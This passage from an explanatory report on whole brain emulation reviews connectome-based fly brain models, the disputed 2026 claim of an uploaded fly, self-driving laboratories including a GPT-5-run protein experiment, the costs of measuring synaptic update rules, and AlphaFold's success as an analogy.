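The sign of each connection comes from Eckstein and colleagues' transmitter predictions. The model treats neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, even those that release dopamine. Under the model's equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire.

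The team tuned only the 0.275 and took all the other numbers from earlier studies. They chose 0.275 so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

To make a prediction, the researchers switch on some neurons in the model and see which others fire. They can then use light to switch the same neurons on or off in real flies. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would have no effect, four made the proboscis lift. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been 87% accurate. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that made the proboscis lift.

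Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% without that large test. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one little-understood class of taste neurons attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not if the sugar was strong enough, and experiments confirmed both. In a circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate that cell strongly.

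These results depend on the real wiring. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real map, but in only one of 100 simulations when the team randomly shuffled the connection weights.

The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so silencing one has no effect unless it is already active. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom silences a neuron that normally holds the response back. The model did not predict this. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron that seems to use neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When the researchers assumed that glutamate excites instead of inhibits, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and its false positives in the large test rose from 1% to 16%. Shiu and colleagues therefore trust broad differences between conditions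 more than any particular firing rate.

### Fitting the missing numbers with machine learning

Real neurons differ in how quickly they respond and how strongly their synapses act. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used machine learning to estimate these differences without recording from any neurons. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion.

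The wiring map fixed which neurons connect and by how many synapses. The team assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and response time, and that all synapses from one particular type to another have the same strength. This left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

They then trained the model to estimate motion in short videos. A small second network converted the model's activity into the estimate. This second network received the activity at only one instant, so the model had to detect the motion. The training software repeatedly adjusted the 734 numbers, and those in the second network, to reduce the error.

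The team trained 50 models from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Researchers already knew which change 32 types of neuron respond to more, and the models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the best-known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into them do not detect motion.

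Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light preferences well, but predicted the motion detectors' preferred directions poorly. Trained models given only the average connections between cell types also did badly.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can fill in what a brain scan leaves out. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for. Motion detection is easy to turn into a training task, but nobody could write down a comparable task for most of a human brain. The 50 models also ended up with different values for the unknown numbers, even though they had the same wiring and similar scores.

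Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this ambiguity theoretically in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. An earlier version, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes a "teacher" network that represents the real brain and a "student" network that learns to reproduce its activity. The student has the teacher's exact wiring but has to estimate the properties of its neurons and synapses. The wiring was often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network performed a specific task.

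Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, according to the summary of this result in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*. This is encouraging for brains too large to record in full. It is unclear how small the subset could be for a real brain, and real neurons may follow different equations from the model's.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

Shiu is head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that aims to emulate human brains. In early March 2026 one of Eon's founders posted a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces the announcement, which gave the brain model's accuracy in predicting movement as 95%. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive Andregg (2026) called the result "a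 real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioural accuracy.

The 91% matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study, which used a brain model with no body. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons would fire or affect feeding, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Two days later, Eon Systems explained its virtual fly in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints that other researchers based on X-ray scans of a fly. The software runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, sends its output to the body, runs the body for 15 milliseconds, and feeds what the body senses back to the brain.

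| Event in the virtual world | Neurons stimulated | Neurons read out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar touches the mouthparts or legs | taste neurons | MN9 | feeding |
| The fly tastes food as it walks | taste neurons | DNa01, DNa02 and oDN1 | turning and forward speed |
| Dust collects on the antennae | touch neurons | antennal descending neurons | grooming |
| The fly sees its surroundings | visual neurons, through Lappalainen's model | none with much influence yet | almost none |

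Except for MN9, the neurons in the third column are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon used only a few. In a real fly, the commands go to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs. FlyWire's map doesn't include the nerve cord, so Eon used software controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements. When oDN1 fires, the controller generates the walking movements. The team set by hand how strongly each event stimulates the brain and how much each descending neuron affects the body.

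Eon was open about most of this. In its technical account, it called the visual activity "decorative", although the video showed a large display of brain activity beside the fly. Eon also acknowledged that the model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg admitted in the announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories. By the definitions used in this field, the virtual fly is at best a frozen emulation of part of a fly's nervous system.

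### What the critics disputed

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, shares Eon's long-term goal but rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation argues that a body controller that already produces walking can hide the brain model's mistakes, because it turns even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation suspects that a random signal generator, or another animal's brain, could have produced similar behaviour.

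Neuroscientists raised the same possibility in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon used, said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

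Turaga's objection is stronger for walking than for feeding. The controller supplies the gait, so a random network could make the fly walk just by activating oDN1 now and then. Feeding at the right time requires the taste neurons to activate MN9, which they almost never did in Shiu's 2024 test when the weights were shuffled. The wiring therefore probably helps determine the virtual fly's actions, but the 2024 study had already shown this, and the video added no new test.

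### A fly body with a worm's brain

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington gave the critics a working example. In *The digital sphinx*, which eLife published with its reviewers' comments, they connected a simulated fly body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs. The fly body sent sensory signals to the worm network, and an artificial neural network converted the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's leg muscles.

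The team kept the worm network fixed and trained only the artificial networks that connected it to the body. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded movements that matched a real fly's steps. After training, the fly walked realistically.

The trained translator must have learned most of the instructions for walking on six legs, since nobody thinks a worm's brain contains them. Brunton's team argued that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because it would also give the translator a rich mixture of changing signals. If right and wrong brains both produce a walking fly after training, the walking is almost no evidence about which brain is inside.

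The reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted a better experiment. The team hadn't tried a random network, so its explanation was still a guess. One pointed out that worms crawl with a rhythmic wave, and that the translator might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. Another suspected that the trick would be harder for behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

The sphinx also differs from the system Eon describes. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but according to Eon's own account, the team set the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. A hand-set link to a few named neurons can't learn to compensate for a wrong brain the way Brunton's translator could. But the two systems have the same weakness in walking, because a trained network moves the legs in both.

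### Doom, Mario and the male fly map

After Google and Janelia announced the male fly map in September 2026, programmers quickly connected it to video games. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) describes software engineer Alex Wormuth's version of the 1993 shooting game Doom. His program converts each frame into signals for 3,335 neurons that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour. It simulates all the neurons in the map and translates their activity into turning, moving and shooting.

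Unlike Eon's fly, Wormuth's model has a way to learn. When the character gets hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, where real flies store learned associations. An earlier version failed to learn a simple association in tests, and Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the current one is learning to survive longer. Infobae reported that the character still couldn't survive after thousands of rounds.

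Other programmers had the virtual fly control Mario, who repeatedly jumped into a wall, or fly around in Minecraft. Jessica Paquette said she had written the Mario program for fun, entirely with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest general model. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) reports that Wormuth also used an OpenAI tool, and that another developer got a fly to parallel park after hundreds of failed attempts. Arie Matsliah, who worked on the 2024 fly brain model, told the newspaper that the map had come out just as AI coding tools became much more capable.

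Leong (2026) argues in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that these demonstrations confirm the map is useful in practice, because the fly brain turns arbitrary inputs into decisions. But almost any network will turn inputs into outputs, and the programmers decided which outputs counted as shooting or steering. There is also no real fly playing Doom to compare with the simulated one. The simulation's failure at the game doesn't show that the map is wrong, and success wouldn't show that the simulation works like a fly's brain.

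The demonstrations show that AI has made it much easier to turn a published map into a running simulation. One person with a coding tool can now do it in days. This speeds up the programming but not the collection of missing data.

The male map includes the nerve cord, so it could still fix one of the virtual fly's biggest problems. A team could simulate the fly's own leg circuits and rely much less on trained controllers, but it would have to work out how each motor neuron moves its muscle.

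### Telling emulation from imitation

The easiest test is to replace the brain model and see whether the behaviour changes. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested trying a randomly connected brain. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also proposed shuffling the real connectome or substituting another simple system that produces changing signals. Each replacement should get the same training as the original, since a trained interface can compensate for a bad brain model. If the replacements behave just as well, the behaviour isn't evidence that the brain model is right. If they do worse, the wiring matters, but the model could still have many details wrong.

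The Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. Shiu's model would fail that comparison because its neurons don't fire without input. It may do better on a test of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which the active spot moves as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced this pattern, so even very simple simulated neurons can pass some of these tests.

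A model can predict familiar activity well and still have the wrong connections, as one program did with the simulated zebrafish. A stronger test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly and compare what happens. Shiu's team did this for feeding in 2024, and their result is more convincing than anything in the virtual fly video. The same test could be applied to many more behaviours, especially ones the modellers hadn't seen when they built the model.

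One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how Brunton's team would have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't deliberately put in the wrong brain. Another suggested checking whether a model uses only a few neurons for a behaviour, since the sphinx used many. Using many neurons might be a useful warning sign, but real brains often do so too. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, and Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to work on validation.

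Uploading a particular fly would require a stricter test, because the emulation should have that fly's memories. A team could train one fly to avoid a smell, leave another untrained, and scan and emulate both. The team should choose all the emulations' settings without knowing which fly was trained, and only the trained fly's emulation should avoid the smell. Shiu's method gives every synapse the same strength, so it would probably fail this test unless the training had changed the number of synapses.

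## Self-driving laboratories for measuring neurons and synapses

Even if a scan showed which synapses had changed in the trained fly's brain, it wouldn't show the rule that changed them, which an emulation needs to keep learning. The most direct way to find such rules is to stimulate living neurons and measure what happens, probably very many times. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots run them, might do this much faster than people. Such laboratories already work for some kinds of biology, but neurons grow slowly and are hard to record from.

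### What an update rule has to predict

The best-known update rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common version of the rule is:

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, and the other four letters are numbers that researchers fit to recordings. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, researchers worked out such a curve for one type of synapse from only about a hundred recordings.

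The rule has no terms for sleep, stress, hormones or drugs, which affect learning by changing enzymes, gene activity and protein production inside the cell. Researchers also fit such rules to artificial patterns of stimulation, and nobody knows whether the rules hold for natural brain activity. The rules for forming and removing synapses may be even more complicated. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) reviews many possible influences, including recent and long-term activity, the animal's age, the size of the synapse, its neighbours and local supplies within the cell.

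The memo therefore proposes a much richer dataset. Each entry would record that a neuron of type X, in state Y, received inputs Z and was in state W after a time T. A machine-learning model trained on enough of these entries could predict W from X, Y, Z and T.

Detailed scans destroy the brain, so they can't supply such entries. The memo's alternative is to grow human neurons from stem cells in small wells. A robot would stimulate each neuron with light or electricity, preserve it after a set time, and stain it to read its molecules. This still doesn't give a true before-and-after pair, since nobody can take the same detailed reading of a neuron before the experiment. Researchers would have to estimate its starting state from similar neurons preserved earlier, and any differences between the neurons would make the rule less precise.

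### How the closed loop works

A self-driving laboratory starts with a model of the system and an estimate of how uncertain that model is. Software uses the model to choose an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software updates the model with the result before choosing the next experiment.

One standard method is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, x)]

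Here x is a possible experiment, y is its result, θ stands for the unknown numbers in the rule, and H measures uncertainty about them. The gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment.

Suppose two candidate rules both predict that a synapse will strengthen after a burst of activity, but only one predicts that the change will last a day if the cell can't make new proteins. Measuring the synapse right after the burst would do little to show which rule is correct. Blocking protein production and measuring the synapse a day later would be slower but could rule one of them out.

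This method only helps choose among the rules that the model can represent. If all those rules leave out the same hormone, the laboratory could spend years refining the wrong rule. Sandberg had the same worry about davidad's plan, and a faster experimental loop doesn't remove it.

### Robots that record from neurons

Patch clamping is the standard way to measure a neuron's electrical behaviour in detail. A researcher presses a tiny glass pipette against the cell, applies suction until the membrane seals tightly to the glass, then breaks through the membrane inside the tip. The pipette can detect voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Patching two neurons at once lets the researcher measure the connection between them, as Holler and colleagues did.

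A skilled person records from only about ten neurons a day by patch clamp, and between 30% and 90% of attempts succeed. *Patch-walking, a coordinated multi-pipette patch clamp for efficiently finding synaptic connections* (Yip, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with two pipettes that it can clean and reuse. Researchers usually withdraw both pipettes after testing a pair of cells. The robot instead leaves one in place and moves the other to a new cell, so it can test n − 1 pairs from n cells instead of n/2.

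The robot recorded from 71 neurons in 136 attempts, or 52%. They formed 44 pairs, compared with 35 for the usual method, a gain of about a quarter, though the formula allows nearly a doubling. Only 29 pairs passed quality checks, and the team found three synapses among them. Over seven days, the robot averaged about ten neurons a day, the same as a skilled person. At that rate, one robot would need about 270 years to record from a million neurons and about 6,400 years to find a million synapses.

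Larger set-ups can test more connections per experiment. Yip and colleagues note that the Allen Institute tested 20,949 possible connections with eight pipettes, or about 12 per experiment. Another group with a similar machine raised this to 41 by cleaning and reusing the pipettes. *Robotic Fast Patch Clamp in Brain Slices Based on Stepwise Micropipette Navigation* describes a robot that brings the pipette to the neuron almost twice as fast as a person does, and a control method that improves the success rate for sealing by 25%. These gains are useful, but a million measurements would require a thousandfold improvement or more.

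People also still do a lot of the work. Yip's team prepared the brain slices and selected the cells. JoVE's *Automated Image-Guided Patch Clamp Technique for Studying Neurons in Brain Slices* (2025) demonstrates a procedure in which software finds fluorescent cells and lowers the pipette, but a person sets up the slice, focuses the microscope, calibrates the controls and chooses the target.

Patch clamping is also a poor way to study slow changes. Yip's robot held pairs of cells for up to 45 minutes, which is long enough to see a synapse strengthen but not to find out whether it is still stronger a week later.

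Light can reach far more neurons than pipettes can. In optogenetics, biologists genetically modify neurons so that light switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using a wiring map to decide which neurons to stimulate, then recording how the others respond. This would produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Researchers have proposed doing this for the entire nervous system of *C. elegans*. But an effectome describes a brain at one time, so to find the update rules, a team would have to measure it repeatedly as the animal learned.

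Some experiments already adapt to recordings from a living brain. Researchers have trained a model on neural activity from a mouse's visual system, used it to design pictures that should strongly excite particular neurons, and tested the pictures on the same mouse. This is nearly a full closed loop, but it tests how neurons respond to pictures, not how their synapses change.

### What GPT-5 did in a robotic laboratory

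OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran one of the largest recent tests of a self-driving biology laboratory, on a problem unrelated to neurons. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston to try to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up bacteria rather than living cells.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a loop that began with GPT-5 designing a plate of recipes. A program rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

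The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two plates had serious design errors, one caused by a unit conversion mistake.

Smith and colleagues say that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies, but Ginkgo's staff also did some of the harder work, including writing all the robots' protocols and making the bacterial extract. When identical wells gave very different results, the staff tested by hand how well the robots could dispense each ingredient. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and manually ran the tube tests on which the record price was based.

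It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and showed it the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but the effect of each change is unknown. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the previous recipe's cost. The standard protocol used less of both, in amounts GPT-5 didn't choose, so some of the saving came from the protocol.

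The experiment is good evidence that robots can run tens of thousands of tests with few people, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 chose the tests well. Smith and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots. For the first three rounds, they had another AI model score GPT-5's designs, but the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

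OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that self-driving laboratories remove that bottleneck. This is more plausible for protein synthesis, where results are available the next day, than for neurons. Neurons take one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin, about 36 to 108 times as long as the protein reactions took.

### The cost of a million measurements

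The memo estimates the cost of measuring update rules with automated equipment. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped make these rough estimates, which are for laboratories that don't exist. Each estimate assumes a campaign of about a year. The last column divides the total cost by the number of measurements.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Culture systems | Equipment | Supplies | Total | Cost of each |
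|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $2–5 million | $0.5 million | about $5 million | about $500 |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $20–40 million | $50 million | about $100 million | about $100 |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $200–400 million | $500 million | $0.5–1 billion | $50–100 |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $2–4 billion | $3–5 billion | $5–10 billion | $50–100 |

A culture system is an automated incubator with robots that feed the cells. It would hold about 38,000 wells and grow roughly 200,000 wells of neurons a year. Imaging one sample would take 15 to 60 minutes. The table uses 30 minutes per sample and 17,000 samples per microscope per year, so the microscopes would run almost continuously. At 60 minutes per sample, the laboratory would need twice as many microscopes.

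Better robots wouldn't reduce these totals by much, because machines already do most of the work in these estimates. The main costs are chemicals to keep the cells alive and microscope time. Smith and colleagues similarly report that supplies cost more than staff in self-driving laboratories. AI could save more by choosing better experiments. If it learned as much from 10 million measurements as a simpler method would from 100 million, the cost would fall from $5–10 billion to $0.5–1 billion.

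More equipment also doesn't make neurons mature faster. If each of six rounds needed newly grown neurons, growth alone would take six to 18 months. A laboratory could avoid some of this delay by starting a new batch every week, so that mature neurons were always available. This would work if the next experiment only needed a different stimulus, but if it needed another type of neuron or an altered gene, the laboratory would have to start growing cells again. More equipment wouldn't shorten an experiment that measures how a synapse changes over a week, either.

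Success in a dish might not carry over to a brain, because the neurons would be a few months old and would lack the signals that a brain and body provide. Growing several cell types together, as in davidad's organoids, would restore some of the missing interactions but would also make each neuron's inputs harder to control.

However, a project might have to pay most of this cost only once. According to the memo, people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules. If so, the same rules could serve many emulations, although emulating someone with unusual genes might require new experiments on cells with those genes.

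### Simulating the molecules instead

Another way to find the rules is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulation can record every molecule at every moment without destroying anything, so the memo estimates that one simulation could be as informative as 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. Researchers also wouldn't have to wait for neurons to grow.

The memo bases its computing estimate on *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* (Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an enzyme that helps strengthen synapses. The simulation covered one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal. The memo estimates that simulating ten seconds of biological time takes about ten days on one supercomputer node. Learning usually involves minutes or hours, which would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Including the other important molecules might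 multiply this by another 10 to 100.

That works out to between $20,000 and $2 million per simulation, even if programmers adapt the software to run on graphics processors, which they haven't yet done. The memo concludes that a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory measurement. After allowing for the extra information, it would still cost 10 to 1,000 times as much. A million simulations would cost between $20 billion and $2 trillion.

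AI could reduce the computation these simulations need more easily than it could shorten an experiment, because better algorithms might avoid tracking every molecule but can't make a cell grow in a day. *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity* shows that less detail is sometimes enough. Its model reproduces known ways of triggering the strengthening and weakening of synapses without tracking where each molecule is. But it leaves out the later chain of reactions that makes the change happen, partly because researchers have measured little of it.

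Simulations also can't replace experiments completely, because researchers have to know how the molecules behave before they can simulate them. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* (Graupner and Brunel, 2007) modelled the same enzyme as a switch with two stable states, which a burst of calcium could turn on. Such a switch could help a synapse stay strong. In Bartol and colleagues' more detailed simulation, the enzyme didn't behave as a switch under realistic conditions, but it stayed active for longer because another protein interfered with the one that turns it off. Bartol and colleagues want laboratories to measure how strong this effect is.

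### How many measurements are enough

Nobody has tried to learn all the update rules for even one type of neuron. According to the memo, detailed models of single signalling pathways have needed 1,000 to 10,000 measurements, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. With 1,000 types, a million measurements would give 1,000 per type, and a hundred million would give 100,000.

Whether 1,000 measurements are enough depends on how the influences combine. Suppose a laboratory tests five levels of each influence, such as five doses of dopamine. Testing every combination would take 625 measurements for four influences and 78,125 for seven. A good model wouldn't need data on every combination, but it would need enough to learn which influences change each other's effects.

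The cheapest way to find out would be to study one type of neuron thoroughly. By the memo's estimates, 10,000 measurements would cost about $5 million. A team could train models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them, test each model on new combinations of inputs, and see how quickly the errors fall. In many machine-learning problems, the error roughly follows this formula:

error = E₀ + a × N^(−b)

N is the number of measurements, E₀ is the error that would remain no matter how many the team made, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error above E₀. If b is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data, and even a hundred million measurements might not be enough.

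Repeating identical experiments would show how much of E₀ is random variation between neurons. If E₀ were much larger than this variation, either the model would be unsuitable or the team would be failing to measure something important. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem. The team could then study a second type of neuron. If what it had learned from the first type greatly reduced the number of measurements needed for the second, the whole brain might require closer to a million measurements than a hundred million.

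The tests would also have to run for weeks, because an emulation applies its update rules over and over, and small errors can build up. If a rule made every synapse 0.1% too strong each hour and nothing corrected the error, synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be after a month. A model that predicts the next hour almost perfectly could still be useless for emulating a researcher. The team would have to compare the model's predictions with measurements of neurons that had grown and received stimulation for just as long as the model had run.

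Rules that passed these tests would still need a trial in a whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining recordings, wiring maps and molecular measurements from the same worms, fish or flies to find out which details an emulation needs. A team could scan an untrained worm, give its emulation the update rules and the same training as real worms, and check whether it learns and forgets at the same rate. If it didn't, the team would need better measurements before trying anything larger.

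## AlphaFold as a model for accelerating emulation

Even a million measurements of neurons would be useful only if software could learn the update rules from them. People who hope that it could usually cite AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century before AlphaFold largely solved it in 2020. AlphaFold is a narrow AI that can't hold a conversation, write a program or plan an experiment. If similar tools could do as much for brains, people could speed up emulation without building anything close to general AI.

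### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred of them. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years.

Calculating a protein's shape is hard because there are so many possibilities. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the number at about 10⁴⁷ for a chain of only 100 amino acids. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) points out that there was also no formula accurate enough to pick the right shape from the many that looked almost as plausible.

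*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, gets around this. It takes as input the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, and any known shapes of similar proteins. The related sequences contain clues about the protein's shape because positions that tend to change together are probably close together in the folded protein. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may be harmless only when the other changes to match.

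The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of the relationships between every pair of amino acids. It uses each table to update the other 48 times. It also pushes the pairs toward a consistent geometry, since two amino acids can't be far apart if both are next to a third. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. It starts with all the pieces at one point, then moves and rotates them into place. The software feeds the result back into the network several times to refine it. The output is the position of every atom except hydrogen, plus a confidence score for each amino acid. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

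DeepMind trained the network on protein shapes that biologists had published by April 2018. The team then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, and trained a new network on a mixture of the most confident predictions and the published shapes. This made the system considerably more accurate.

### The contests of 2018 and 2020

CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, shows how large the improvement was. The organisers give participants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Their main score, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines, is:

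GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions when the two shapes are lined up. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within one ångström, 90% within two and all of them within four would score 90. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

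According to Hill and Stein, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) credit that year's progress to networks that predicted distances between amino acids. DeepMind then replaced its system with a completely different one, which averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

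### The conditions behind the success

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish them. By 2021 biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. Hill and Stein put the cost of one structure at $100,000 or more, and Mohnen and Gans at $100,000 to $300,000, so the collection cost very roughly $10–30 billion. DeepMind didn't have to pay this, because laboratories had produced the structures for their own research.

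DNA sequencing supplied a second, much cheaper source of data. One database that Jumper and colleagues used contains 2.2 billion protein sequences. AlphaFold is much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, but having more than 100 improves accuracy only a little.

CASP supplied the blind test and the agreed score. The input also contained enough information, in principle, for a program to find the answer. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) states that a protein's amino acid sequence fully specifies its structure. This is a simplification, because many proteins have several working shapes, but it is accurate enough for most proteins in the contest.

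The 2024 contest showed how much these conditions matter, because it included problems that lacked some of them. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede et al., 2025) reports that predictions for single proteins were about as good as experiments could verify. For RNA, a related kind of molecule, deep learning was no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA may also be a harder problem.

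Antibodies attached to their targets were also difficult to predict, probably because the two molecules didn't evolve together and their sequences contain no clues about how they fit. Of ten prediction targets with several distinct shapes, only one yielded an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

The contest's results on drug binding are the most relevant to emulation, because inferring a synapse's strength from its shape is a similar problem. Participants had to predict how strongly various small molecules attach to a protein. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the measurements, which means they put roughly 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions didn't improve when the organisers gave participants the experimental structures of the molecules attached to the protein, so knowing how the molecules fit together was not enough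 to predict how strongly they bind.

### How the stages of emulation compare

| | Protein shapes | Tracing neurons | Predicting activity | Update rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to learn from | about 100,000 proteins | more than 700,000 expert decisions | minutes or hours per animal | about 100 recordings for the best-known rule |
| Cheap extra data | billions of sequences | artificial neuron shapes | recordings of other animals, with mixed results | none yet |
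| Score | one main score since the 1990s | error rates and distance traced before an error | prediction error | none agreed |
| Does the input contain the answer? | usually | usually, if no slices are missing | only partly | unknown |

Tracing neurons meets most of the conditions. The networks learn from images that people have labelled, and experts can usually check the result against the same images. Google used artificial neuron shapes to train PATHFINDER, much as DeepMind used AlphaFold's own predictions to train AlphaFold. So it is not surprising that tracing has improved so much. But tracing a brain requires greater reliability than predicting a protein's shape, because one false merge can ruin the map of a neuron's wiring, while a protein model with a few misplaced amino acids can still be very useful.

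Some properties of synapses have much more training data than others for reading them from images. The network that identifies transmitters in flies had about a million labelled synapses to learn from, and it did well on common transmitters. But the most direct evidence on how a synapse's size relates to its strength comes from ten pairs of neurons, which is too few to expect a model like AlphaFold to learn from.

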